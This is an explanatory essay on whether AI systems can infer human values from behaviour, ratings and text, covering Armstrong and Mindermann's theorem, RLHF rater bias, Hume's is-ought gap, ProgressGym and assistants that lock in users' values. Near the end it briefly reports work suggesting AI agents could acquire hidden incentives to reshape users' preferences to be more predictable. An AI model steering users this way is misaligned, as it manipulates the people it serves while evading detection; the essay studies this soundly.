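Ten thousand more choices between cake and fruit would not distinguish between these possibilities. Adding other foods helps a little. If Ann picks fruit over crackers 3 times in 4, b·d for that pair is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap between cake and fruit is therefore twice the gap between fruit and crackers, whatever b is. But a negative b would still reverse her whole ranking.

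A friend bringing Ann a snack should choose the same one whether b is 1 or 2. The size of b matters only if the friend has to weigh Ann's wishes against someone else's, for example when only one slice is left. The sign of b always matters, because a friend who gets it wrong will bring the snack Ann likes least.

Skalse and colleagues took b as given and positive when they analysed choices of this kind. On that assumption, the rate at which Ann mistakenly picks fruit shows how strongly she prefers cake. If she were perfectly rational, she would pick cake every time, whether she preferred it slightly or enormously.

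Hardly anyone consistently picks what they like less, so b = −1 may seem unrealistic. A more familiar possibility is that Ann values fruit more, because she wants to stay healthy, but the smell of cake tempts her. Suppose b is 1, she values fruit more by 1 point, and the smell adds 3.2 points to the cake's appeal. The cake's net advantage is then −1 + 3.2 = 2.2 points, so she again picks it 9 times in 10. But an observer who assumes that her only errors are random will become more and more confident that she values cake more.

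### Why any reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how people err. Their hypothetical observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her longer would add nothing.

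They model the person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is all the reasoning, habit and bias that turns R into behaviour. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π, meaning someone with those values and that way of planning would do exactly what she does.

They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. Everything Ann would ever do is therefore compatible with her loving cake, hating it, or caring only about something unrelated to it.

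Unlike in the soup example, more observation can't help here, because Ann's complete policy already covers every possible café. Acting without knowing R is also risky. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann define a helper's regret as how far it falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the helper does, for some reward function its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

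### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

A planner that ignores a person's values looks like a cheat, and a sensible observer might exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but which nobody would accept as an account of a person. Applied to Ann, they are:

- Ann values nothing, and her planner just produces her actual behaviour.
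- Ann gives 1 point to whatever she in fact does and 0 to anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Ann gives −1 point to whatever she in fact does and 0 to anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. In every compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is the policy plus a few lines of code, such as an instruction to pick the action with the highest score, so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

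Suppose the shortest program for Ann's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and the instruction to apply a planner to a reward function takes 100 bits. No compatible pair can then be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction would produce a program for the policy shorter than the shortest one. If a degenerate pair is 100 bits longer than the policy's shortest program, its length is 1,000,100 bits. The pair that truly describes Ann can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than the degenerate pair, and it will be longer if it contains much information that the policy doesn't determine.

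Simplicity also doesn't distinguish Ann's values from their opposite. If the planner p and reward function R truly describe her, then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour, because −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so an observer who judges only by simplicity can't tell whether Ann is pursuing her values or systematically defeating them.

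Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores values, since it runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated doesn't exclude degenerate explanations either, since an observer could use one for some situations and another for the rest.

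### What the proof leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, but they call this a conjecture, and nothing above proves it. One of their reasons is that people's biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Ann's planner would have to include the size of such effects on her.

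It would also have to classify some of her choices as mistakes, and people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer.

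This makes the conjecture plausible. But goals explain so much of what people do that the shortest program for someone's behaviour might itself work by representing goals and ways of pursuing them. The true pair might then be hardly longer than the degenerate ones. The reversed pair would still be a problem, because the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language. Without this assumption, someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as picking the highest score, can be written as short programs. How short is a matter of judgement, because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

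More importantly, their observer sees only behaviour. They use a game of poker to illustrate what else it might look at. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has it. She stays in, either because she is judging by the cards, expects to win and wants the money, or because she is judging by Bob's confidence, expects to lose and wants to flatter him by letting him win. If Alice were a program, someone reading her code might be able to tell which, but only if they knew what its variables stood for. With a person, they would have to work out what her brain activity stands for.

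### Assumptions that behaviour cannot confirm

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or how they err that their behaviour cannot confirm. One such assumption is that b is positive. Another is that the smell of cake is a temptation for Ann rather than one of the things she values about cake.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give everyday examples of assumptions about people's values. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others rank a person's values, for instance by putting moral values above matters of taste, or concern wishes people would rather not have, such as those that come from unconscious prejudice. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete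 list would be far too long to write by hand.

They also simulated what can happen when a system treats behaviour as preference. A program recommended videos to users, who were more likely to finish a video if it matched their preferences or if they were susceptible to its tricks, such as cliffhangers. When the program knew everything about the users and chose the videos they were most likely to finish, they finished about 77% of them but ended up, on average, 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. When it chose the videos that best matched their preferences, they finished only 46% but ended up about 3 points better off. The size of these differences means little, because the researchers chose the formula for the points. But anyone who judged the two ways of choosing videos by how many people finished would prefer the one that left users worse off.

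### How people read one another

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree with each other's judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. An obvious candidate is the assumption that other people are much like oneself. A girl knows that pain is unpleasant without having to infer it from her own behaviour. If she assumes that a boy who has fallen over and is crying has similar drives to hers and plans in a similar way, she can dismiss the possibility that he wanted to hurt himself.

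This inference depends on assuming that people are similar, which is reasonable because they share most of their biology. The assumption is less helpful where people differ, such as in how much health they would give up for cake. Even when observers agree, they may all be making the same mistake. A language model has no human body or drives of its own to compare with, so it can't start from the same assumption as the girl.

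People can also say what they want. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Ann is tempted by cake against her better judgement and that she simply prefers it. Ann then says she wishes she had taken the fruit. What the observer should conclude depends on when people say such things:

- If 80% of people who gave in to temptation would say it, but only 20% of people who simply prefer cake, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of temptation.
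- If her doctor is listening and she would say it either way, the odds stay at 1 to 1.
- If people usually say the opposite of what they feel, so that the percentages are the other way round, the odds become 4 to 1 against temptation.

Inferring people's values from what they say requires assuming that they mostly mean what they say and know what they want. Asking them more questions can't establish this, because their answers are also behaviour. The complete policy in the theorem already includes everything Ann would say under any questioning. The assumption is reasonable much of the time, but Gorman and Armstrong caution that people often don't state what they really want.

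Inferring values from behaviour is safer when people are trying to make themselves understood. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse a setting in which a person and a machine both work towards the person's goal. The person then has a reason to teach the machine, and the best joint strategy can include actions meant to communicate. For example, Ann might point at the fruit instead of leaving the machine to work out her wishes from her lunch. But this only helps if the machine already assumes that she is cooperating and that she knows what she wants.

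### Values that explain other values

People also have many preferences that they never get a chance to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never seen the cousin near one. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. On this account, people value many things as means to something else, so an observer who knows some of their values and beliefs can work out others.

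His main example is a woman called Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. The vaccine is then worth 0.12 × 100 = 12 to her. If the injection itself is worth −5, she gains 7 overall and should get it. An observer who sees her get the vaccine can also reason backwards and infer that she wants to avoid flu.

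This improves on methods that would only record vaccination as something Miriam finds rewarding, which would give no reason to expect her to avoid a friend with flu. But the inference depends on knowing what she believes and assuming that she chooses sensible means to her ends. Suppose Miriam wants flu and reliably picks the action least likely to give it to her. She would still get vaccinated and avoid her friend. Links between values let an observer extend what is already known about someone, but they can't show whether that person wants a set of outcomes or their opposites.

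De Font-Reaulx mainly addresses how to generalise to new cases, and he acknowledges that behaviour alone does not determine values. He also leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs. If someone values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, an AI system could infer this correctly, but that would not settle whether it should help him smoke.

### Recovering motives from choices

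The experiments in Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), *Inferring Hidden Motives*, could be read as evidence that the problem is less serious in practice. One player chose between two ways of allocating payoffs to himself and a second player, who had to predict the choice. Each payoff was between 1 and 5, which gave 625 possible games. The researchers modelled the predictor as someone who starts with a rough idea of how selfish, generous or envious people are and revises it after each choice. This model matched people's predictions better than models in which the predictor sorted others into fixed types.

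The method also worked in simulations, where the researchers had set the level of altruism. In 945 pairings, one program made choices and another tried to estimate how altruistic it was. After 24 rounds, the estimates correlated at 0.89 with the true levels. When the researchers applied the method to people, most gave some positive weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own.

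Two assumptions make this possible. The first is that people are more likely to choose what they value more. Stanley and colleagues built this into the model by allowing only positive values for its "temperature", which plays the part of 1/b in Ann's case. One of the programs that people played with always chose the option that gave it less, and the model estimated that it put a negative weight on its own payoff. That was correct, because the researchers had written the program that way. If a person made the same choices because he wanted more but chose badly, the model would produce the same estimate, and it would be wrong.

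The second assumption is that a particular formula lists the motives people have. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas, partly because altruism will look like a dislike of inequality if the formula has no term for altruism. However, they deliberately set aside norms and reputation, so someone who gave a stranger more because he felt that sharing was expected of him would look like someone who cared about the stranger.

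They also faced the same ambiguity of scale as in Ann's case. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 can predict the same behaviour as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so their fitting procedure could not converge on an answer. They solved this by adding a penalty for large weights, a convenient choice that isn't based on anything learned about people.

### Does a model trained on text escape?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies fairly directly to language models, which they did not discuss. A base model learns to predict what people write, which amounts to learning part of their policy. If people wrote only about what they did, a model would be in the same position as the observer who knows everything about Ann's behaviour and can't tell whether she likes cake.

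But people also write about why they and others do things. Novels, advice columns and divorce proceedings are full of claims such as "she only married him to please her father" or "he'd had a few drinks and didn't mean it". These claims separate what people value from the mistakes and pressures that affect what they do, which the theorem shows can't be done from behaviour alone. To predict such writing, a model has to learn how people make that separation. Gorman and Armstrong wrote that learning values has to be at least "semi-supervised", with normative assumptions as the labelled examples. Human writing contains many of these examples, so a model that learns to predict it can pick up far more normative assumptions than anyone could list by hand.

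The theorem still applies to a model trained on text that includes people's explanations, because giving an explanation is also behaviour. A model could represent everyone's values in reverse and still predict the explanations perfectly if it also represented people as describing their values in reverse. Asked what Ann wants, it would give the same answer as a model that represented her values correctly. The difference could matter if developers built a system to act on its internal representation of what people want rather than on what people would say they want. To rule out the reversed representation, developers have to assume that what people say about their values is roughly right.

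That assumption is hard to reject, because the word "want" arguably gets its meaning from how people use it in explanations like these, so it is not clear that everyone could be wrong about who wants what. But people can easily be wrong in particular cases, and they often disagree. Some writers would say that a smoker values smoking, and others that he is addicted and values quitting. A model learns both descriptions, and learning to predict text well does not favour either. A model that leans towards American views may also lean towards American ideas of what counts as a mistake, which Indian readers might not share.

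Language models may still be able to learn values from text despite the need for normative assumptions, but their picture of what people value can be no better than the assumptions they take from human writing and any that their developers add. Whether people should value those things is a separate question.

### What ratings add

Ratings avoid one weakness of ordinary behaviour, because people can judge an option without acting on it. Ann may need willpower to leave a cake uneaten, but she doesn't need it to rate fruit as the better snack. Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment that compared people's clicks on web links with their ratings. Some clicks came from people who were having trouble finding what they wanted, so a system that maximised clicks would have made the problem worse. However, Netflix began with viewers' ratings but later found that data on what people watched was more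 useful for its business.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward models use the same formula as for Ann's snacks, with b set to 1. If raters choose response A over response B 9 times in 10, the reward model learns to score A about 2.2 points higher. The formula assumes that raters tend to choose what they value more.

Given that assumption, comparisons can reveal a great deal. Skalse and colleagues considered raters who compare every possible fragment of behaviour as many times as necessary, and whose choices contain a known level of the kind of noise in Ann's formula. Those choices would determine the reward for everything that could actually happen. Raters who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their choices would show only the order of the options.

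Suppose raters prefer a full answer to a short one 75% of the time, and a short answer to a refusal 90% of the time. If we measure differences in value by the log-odds of these preferences and set a refusal at 0, the short answer is worth 2.2 and the full answer 3.3. A model that always gives short answers is then better than one that gives full answers half the time and refuses the other half, which averages 1.65. If raters always preferred the full answer to the short one, and the short one to a refusal, their choices would not show which model is better.

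This result depends on raters making exactly the kind of mistakes that the formula describes. Raters also usually compare whole responses, so their choices don't show which part of a response they liked. Skalse and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when whole sequences of actions are compared. As with the woman in the queue, an observer can move reward from one step to another in certain ways without changing which sequence has the higher total.

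Biased raters create the same problem as the tempting cake. Suppose A is longer and more confident than B, and raters choose it 9 times in 10. They might value A 2.2 points more because it is more useful, or they might value B 1 point more but find A 3.2 points more appealing because of its confident tone. Both would produce the same percentages. Pooling the ratings also hides whether the choices of B are mistakes or reflect what someone values. They could come from ten people who all prefer A but occasionally choose B by mistake, or from one person who always prefers B while the other nine always prefer A.

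Recording who gave each rating would help distinguish those two cases. Finding out whether a confident tone misled the raters is harder. Developers could let them check the facts and then ask whether they still preferred A. If they changed their minds, most people would trust the second judgement over the first, but that too is a normative assumption.

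## Why common norms may not be the right ones

Even a rater who knew all the facts and wasn't swayed by a confident tone would show only what she approves of, not what she ought to approve of. In the town whose shops serve men before women, careful raters might sincerely prefer a shop assistant who sends women to the back. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide alignment into a normative problem, deciding what values AI systems should have, and a technical problem, making systems act on those values.

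### From "is" to "ought"

Data alone cannot solve the normative problem, for a reason the philosopher David Hume gave in the eighteenth century. He complained that writers on morality go from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. An "ought" adds something new, so it needs a reason. For example, even if nearly everyone in the town approves of serving men first, it doesn't follow that shops ought to do so. That conclusion needs the extra premise that shops ought to do whatever nearly everyone approves of, which is itself an "ought" and can't be supported by counting approvals.

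Widespread approval might still be evidence of what is right. Suppose 101 people judge a moral question independently, each with a 60% chance of being correct. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each person's chance is 40%, it will be right only about 2% of the time. The vote count doesn't show which kind of group voted, so to treat approval as evidence, an observer has to assume that people are better than chance at recognising what is right. This is another normative assumption, like the ones needed to infer values from behaviour. The calculation also depends on independent judgments, and people who grew up under the same rule don't judge it independently.

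Hume held that people become aware of good and evil by feeling approval or disapproval from an imaginatively sensitive and unbiased point of view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. On this account, the ratings of informed and impartial people would count for more than local customs. But developers who wanted such ratings would have to decide who is impartial without relying on the ratings themselves.

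### Principles instead of imitation

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that aligning machines by imitation commits the error Hume identified of inferring what ought to be from what is, which they call the naturalistic fallacy. They consider the reply that a designer can add the premise that machines ought to have our values. That makes the argument valid, but the premise still needs justification. People often cheat a little, and they have biases they don't notice and would disown. Asking experts may not help much, because studies have found that professional ethicists' intuitions are as easily swayed by irrelevant factors as other people's.

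Voting has the same weakness. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), gives the example of a Pennsylvania constitutional convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

Systems that seem to learn good conduct by imitation may depend on an ethical choice someone has already made. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. The paper also discusses the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. If people in some country valued a minority's lives less, a car built on their answers would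 give those lives less weight. The site's designers could avoid this by leaving race out of the scenarios, but that would be their own ethical decision, not one learned from the data.

Kim and colleagues propose to let ethical principles determine what must be true for an action to be right, and to use observation only to find out whether it is true. One of their principles, generalisation, requires a person to be able to act for her reasons even if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. The test is whether he can rationally believe that all of the following could hold together:

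- everyone who wants an item on display and can get away with stealing it does so;
- he still wants the watch and can still get away with stealing it;
- he steals it.

He can't, because shops would install security in response to so much theft. A survey of shop owners could show whether his action passes the principle's test. Two further principles require people to maximise total welfare, as far as they can rationally judge, and to respect other people's autonomy.

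In this scheme, common norms matter only as facts about how people behave. In some places, drivers pull out into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and others expect this and make room. Elsewhere nobody expects it, and it could cause a crash. Custom doesn't make the manoeuvre right, but a self-driving car should still learn the local custom because it affects how dangerous the manoeuvre is.

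The separation is useful, but the principles are open to dispute. Suppose a woman goes to the cinema on Tuesdays to avoid the queue, because Tuesdays are quiet. If enough filmgoers did the same for the same reason, Tuesdays would no longer be quiet, so her plan seems to fail the generalisation test although she does nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues say they are illustrating a method and do not try to defend the particular principles in detail. Their method also requires the part of a system that makes ethical decisions to consist of explicit if-then rules, and a language model's parameters do not take that form.

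### Luck in the data

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, makes a related objection about knowledge. A system that takes all its moral beliefs from data will have true ones only if it is lucky in the data it gets. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from bad data, the messages people sent it on Twitter. Within 15 hours it was calling feminism a cult, and Microsoft took it down the same day.

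Olson proposes giving a system some basic moral principles and having it look for a justification that connects each norm it learns to one of them. If a Twitter user tells it to hate Jews, it can record that some people hold this view without adopting it. The only justification for a convention, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, is that other people expect it, so the system has to follow the evidence about what they expect.

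To test for this, Olson adapts a questionnaire that psychologists have used with children. The system first learns from correct judgements, such as that it is wrong to hit people with a bat. It then learns from the same judgements reversed, along with spurious exceptions, such as that harming people is fine in a coffee shop. Afterwards, its judgements about the conventions should have changed, but not its judgements about the moral rules, and it should be able to trace the moral rules back to a principle. Olson describes this test but does not report running it.

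A system could pass most of this test by sticking to a fixed list of rules. Its developers would have to choose those rules, so whether it had the right ones would depend on luck with its developers instead of its data. In the 1830s, a developer who agreed with the Pennsylvania majority might have built a system whose rules no later argument could change. Olson raises a version of this objection himself, that principles installed by developers rest on the developers' authority, much as commandments rest on God's. He takes the objection seriously but replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society. Abstraction only partly solves the problem, because the Pennsylvania delegates could all have accepted that people deserve fair treatment and still disagreed about what fairness required for black men.

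### When the data include the critics

Both objections apply most strongly to a learner that sees only what people do and approve of. Human writing also contains criticism of norms, replies to that criticism, and accounts of how people changed their minds. To predict an abolitionist's speech, a model has to learn something about what abolitionists found wrong with slavery and which excuses for it they expected to hear.

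A model might then criticise a norm that nobody in its data had criticised, instead of repeating the majority view. Suppose no one in the town has ever objected to serving men first, but people did object when a baker served tall customers before short ones. They said that height has nothing to do with buying bread. A model that had learned this kind of reasoning could point out that being a man has nothing to do with it either.

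But the gap between "is" and "ought" applies here too. That people give up rules for certain kinds of reasons doesn't make those reasons good, and people also argue their way into bad norms. A model that learned to predict the Pennsylvania debate would learn the arguments of both the 77 and the 45, but it could predict both sides accurately without learning which to accept.

Some researchers want to build standards for judging changes in values into AI systems. Edelman and colleagues favour theories of what makes a new value an improvement, from the point of view of the person who holds it or of the moral community, rather than a list of better values. They argue that without such a standard, developers can't protect a system from gradually adopting worse values. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 ICML talk, proposed training models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in social debate.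 This would reward models for giving reasons instead of bare verdicts, but an argument can also win a debate by flattering the audience.

Moving from norms to ways of correcting them is still progress, because people may find it easier to agree on how to correct norms than on the norms themselves. People who disagree about a norm often agree that an argument for it shouldn't rest on false claims or ignore the people the norm harms. Humans face the regress too. The principles of Kim and colleagues also need a defence, and philosophers learned how to judge such defences partly from other people. Hume's point shows that no record of human opinion can guarantee that a learner's values are right, but not that those values will be wrong or that a person who learned from other people has a better guarantee.

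### Learning with no final authority

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski accepts the regress and asks how a system could learn despite it. His *Learning Normativity* defines normativity as correct behaviour, roughly in the sense of the word "should". His main example is language. Nobody can state all the rules of English, and the rules people do state don't quite match how they speak, but children still learn to speak correctly.

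His follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, explains what he thinks a learner of this kind needs. No feedback is perfect, so the system must be able to doubt any correction and reinterpret it later. No loss function, the formula whose value training is designed to lower, is perfect either. Developers intend it to indicate roughly which direction is good, but it sets an exact target, and a powerful system will exploit the difference.

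A common response is to let the system learn what people value instead of having developers write it down. But developers must still specify how it should learn, and they can get that wrong too. Demski therefore wants the system to learn at every level: what to do, what people value, how to find out what they value, and so on. People can give explicit feedback at only a few of these levels, so what the system learns at one level must carry over to others. Otherwise it could remain very uncertain about how to learn, and then it could hardly learn anything else.

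One correction can change the meaning of earlier ones. In an invented case, a robot serving customers in the town considers two rules equally likely to be right: "men first" and "first come, first served". It assumes that each of the shopkeeper's corrections has an 80% chance of agreeing with the right rule. Three times he tells it to serve a man who arrived after a woman. Each correction favours "men first" by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 64 to 1. The fourth time, he tells it to serve a woman who arrived before a man, which lowers the odds to 16 to 1.

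The shopkeeper explains that on the first three occasions a man was shouting at him, and that he would have said the same thing whichever rule was right. If the robot believes him, those three corrections are equally likely under both rules and no longer count. The fourth correction alone gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of first come, first served. This reverses the robot's conclusion, even though the shopkeeper didn't say which rule was right. If the robot had initially given his explanation only a 50% chance of being true, the odds would still favour first come, first served by about 2.7 to 1.

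The robot can apply the same lesson to other feedback. It can give less weight to what the shopkeeper said about refunds while a customer was shouting, and it should also give less weight to his explanation if a woman was shouting at him when he gave it. In the second case, the robot applies a lesson about corrections to a remark about corrections, which is the kind of sharing between levels that Demski wants. But the robot still has to assume that pressure makes feedback less reliable, and someone who thought that customers' anger showed what was right would reject that assumption.

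Demski also wants people to be able to correct how a system thinks, not just what it does, such as by telling the robot never to reason that the loudest customer must be right. The easy way to build this is to add a supervising part to evaluate the rest, but then nothing evaluates the supervisor. One commenter on his post suggested that a system could log its thoughts and have a component that read the log and modified the whole system, including the component itself. The commenter thought a couple of people might solve the problem part-time in a few years. Demski replied that he did not claim it would take many years, but that it was unclear how such a system should update its beliefs, because its trust in an idea could depend on what that idea implied about which ideas to trust.

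A 2021 review by Jérémy with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman praised the agenda as a description of hard open problems but doubted parts of it. The reviewers argued that language has no single correct use, since journalism and fiction follow different norms. This makes it an awkward example of an ideal that a learner could approach. They also found the terms "process", "feedback" and "learning" too vague, and they thought Demski's own technical attempt did not meet his requirement that feedback be open to reinterpretation.

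The reviewers' most serious doubt is about the regress. A system could apply one principle at every level, such as a preference for simple explanations, but something would still have to judge how it applied that principle. If the system judged itself, the result would depend heavily on its starting beliefs, and different systems might reach different conclusions about the same norms. The proposal doesn't rule this out. It makes errors easier to correct, but a system that starts with bad enough assumptions could misread every correction.

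### Nine centuries of changing morals

If a model could learn how people have corrected their norms in the past, it might anticipate corrections they have yet to make. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built data and tests for this purpose in *ProgressGym*. They worry about value lock-in, in which AI systems learn the moral blind spots of their time and entrench them by influencing millions of users.

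"ProgressGym" uses 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. About 96% of the 1.8 million documents are legal texts, and the rest are mostly books. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, the researchers trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to stand in for the people of that time. They described each of the 18 models' values with 19 numbers, based on answers to 5,104 questions about matters such as killing, promises, loyalty and purity.

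An AI system then learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in, going through the nine centuries in order. It has three tasks. In Follow, its values should stay close to those of the current century. In Predict, they should come close to those of later centuries. In Coevolve, the stand-in also learns from the AI system's output, and the score depends on how far the stand-in's values move towards those of later centuries.

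Qiu and colleagues compared methods that retrain the system on each century's preferences with methods that extend the trend in those preferences one or two centuries ahead and train on the forecast. They tested each kind of method with RLHF and with DPO. The table shows the best score for each combination. Higher scores are better, but they are not comparable across tasks.

| Task | Training method | Best without forecasting | Best with forecasting |
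|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | RLHF | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Follow | DPO | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Predict | RLHF | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| Predict | DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Coevolve | RLHF | 38.6 | failed |
| Coevolve | DPO | 36.7 | 39.0 |

Forecasting helped RLHF on the first two tasks, but DPO did better on both without it. The failures in Coevolve occurred because training destroyed the models' ability to follow instructions. The results, which Qiu and colleagues call exploratory, don't show that a model can predict moral change. The models are also doubtful stand-ins for the values of past periods, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, and Qiu and colleagues report that their models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

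A deeper problem is that *ProgressGym* treats later values as better. It says it makes no assumption about the direction of progress, but in Predict and Coevolve a system scores higher for resembling later centuries. The paper's own analysis shows religious themes in the texts peaking in the 16th century and falling sharply after the 17th, which many believers would not call an improvement. A system that perfectly forecast the next century's norms would also forecast the mistaken ones. *ProgressGym* could therefore help researchers study how norms change, but it can't show which changes are improvements.

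### Assistants that hold values in place

An AI system can also alter the norms it is learning. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. A user's values, V, and the assistant's picture of them, M, are points in the same space. So is E, the set of values that would serve the user best in current social conditions. At each step the assistant updates its picture:

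new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

where λ is how quickly it learns. The user's values drift a little at random and move towards her neighbours' values. They also move towards E by w(E − V), as she learns from experience, and towards the assistant's picture of her by α(M − V). The last term represents the assistant's influence. Because M is built from her past values, an assistant that serves her faithfully also pulls her back towards who she was.

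A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. Ignore neighbours and random drift, and suppose that V and M are both 0 when conditions suddenly change and E becomes 1. Let w be 0.1 and α be 0.3. After ten steps, the user's values have moved this far towards E:

- 65% of the way if she has no assistant;
- 49% if her assistant learns quickly (λ = 0.5);
- 29% if it learns slowly (λ = 0.05);
- 25% if it never updates its picture of her (λ = 0).

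In the last case she stays at 25% for good, because the two pulls balance where V = w/(w + α). Tomašev and colleagues conclude that aligning an assistant to a fixed picture of a user risks locking in her values, and that assistants should adapt. They also describe "trust traps", where someone may rely heavily on an assistant that shares her outdated views, because people in their model use an assistant more the closer its picture is to their values.

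The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the evidence for the main assumption is indirect. In experiments cited by Tomašev and colleagues, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views, and short conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs by an average of 20% for at least two months. These experiments show that models can change people's opinions, but not that an assistant built to serve someone's existing values will keep those values from changing for years.

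People can also adapt to conditions without improving. In the town, a woman might have an easier life if she accepted that men go first, so E could represent deference. An assistant that held her to her old belief in equal treatment would then help her, although this would count as a loss in the model. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claim for E and note that resisting society can sometimes be a moral duty.

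Assistants might also steer people toward new values. Tomašev and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that AI agents could acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable. This would be hard to notice, because their measure of misalignment, the distance between V and M, shrinks equally whether the assistant learns what the user values or the user comes to value what the assistant expects. To tell which has happened, developers would need to know what the user valued before she had an assistant, or to compare her with similar people who don't use one.

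## What makes people and models act on the norms they know

An assistant could accurately represent what its user values and still not act on it, and people also ignore norms they know. Suppose a woman visits a country where everyone takes off their shoes before entering a house. She can explain the rule to other tourists and predict which of her hosts will mind if she breaks it, but she walks in with her boots on because her feet are cold.

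The visitor has acquired the norm but isn't motivated to follow it, so teaching her more about it would not help. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* distinguishes between acquiring, complying with and enforcing a norm, and examines whether the motivation to comply with and enforce norms is a basic part of human psychology.

The threat of sanctions doesn't fully explain why people act on the norms they know. A guest who doesn't care what her hosts think will keep her boots on even if they always wince. Mild sanctions work only if something already makes other people's disapproval unpleasant.

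### What genes can supply

The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, which is a reason to doubt that natural selection solved this problem by writing a wish to be fair into people's genes. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A reply to the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in the discussion of his essay *The heritability of human values* (2022), contrasts roughly 25,000 genes with about 100 trillion connections between brain cells. Even at one bit per connection, listing them would take about 16,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold.

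Genes therefore can't specify every connection in an adult's brain. But 775 megabytes could hold hundreds of novels, so lack of space alone doesn't rule out an instruction to be fair. The figure is also only a rough guide to what genes can build, because the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*, 2026).

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner identified a more serious obstacle in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). People learn concepts such as fairness and death from experience, and nothing fixes in advance which brain cells will represent them. Genes therefore can't simply connect "thinking about death" to fear. Turner compares this to programmers trying to make an AI system value trees. Before training the system, they can't write code that reads its estimate of the number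 of trees, because they don't know how it will represent a tree.

Signals from the senses, by contrast, arrive at predictable places, so genes could build a circuit that receives input from the eye, detects cute faces and produces a reward. Turner doubts that learned concepts also end up in roughly the same place in everyone, because the brains of people born blind develop very differently. A circuit connected to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would be connected to the wrong place in a blind person. He first put the chance that genes had found some other way to detect thoughts involving such concepts at under 4%. He raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

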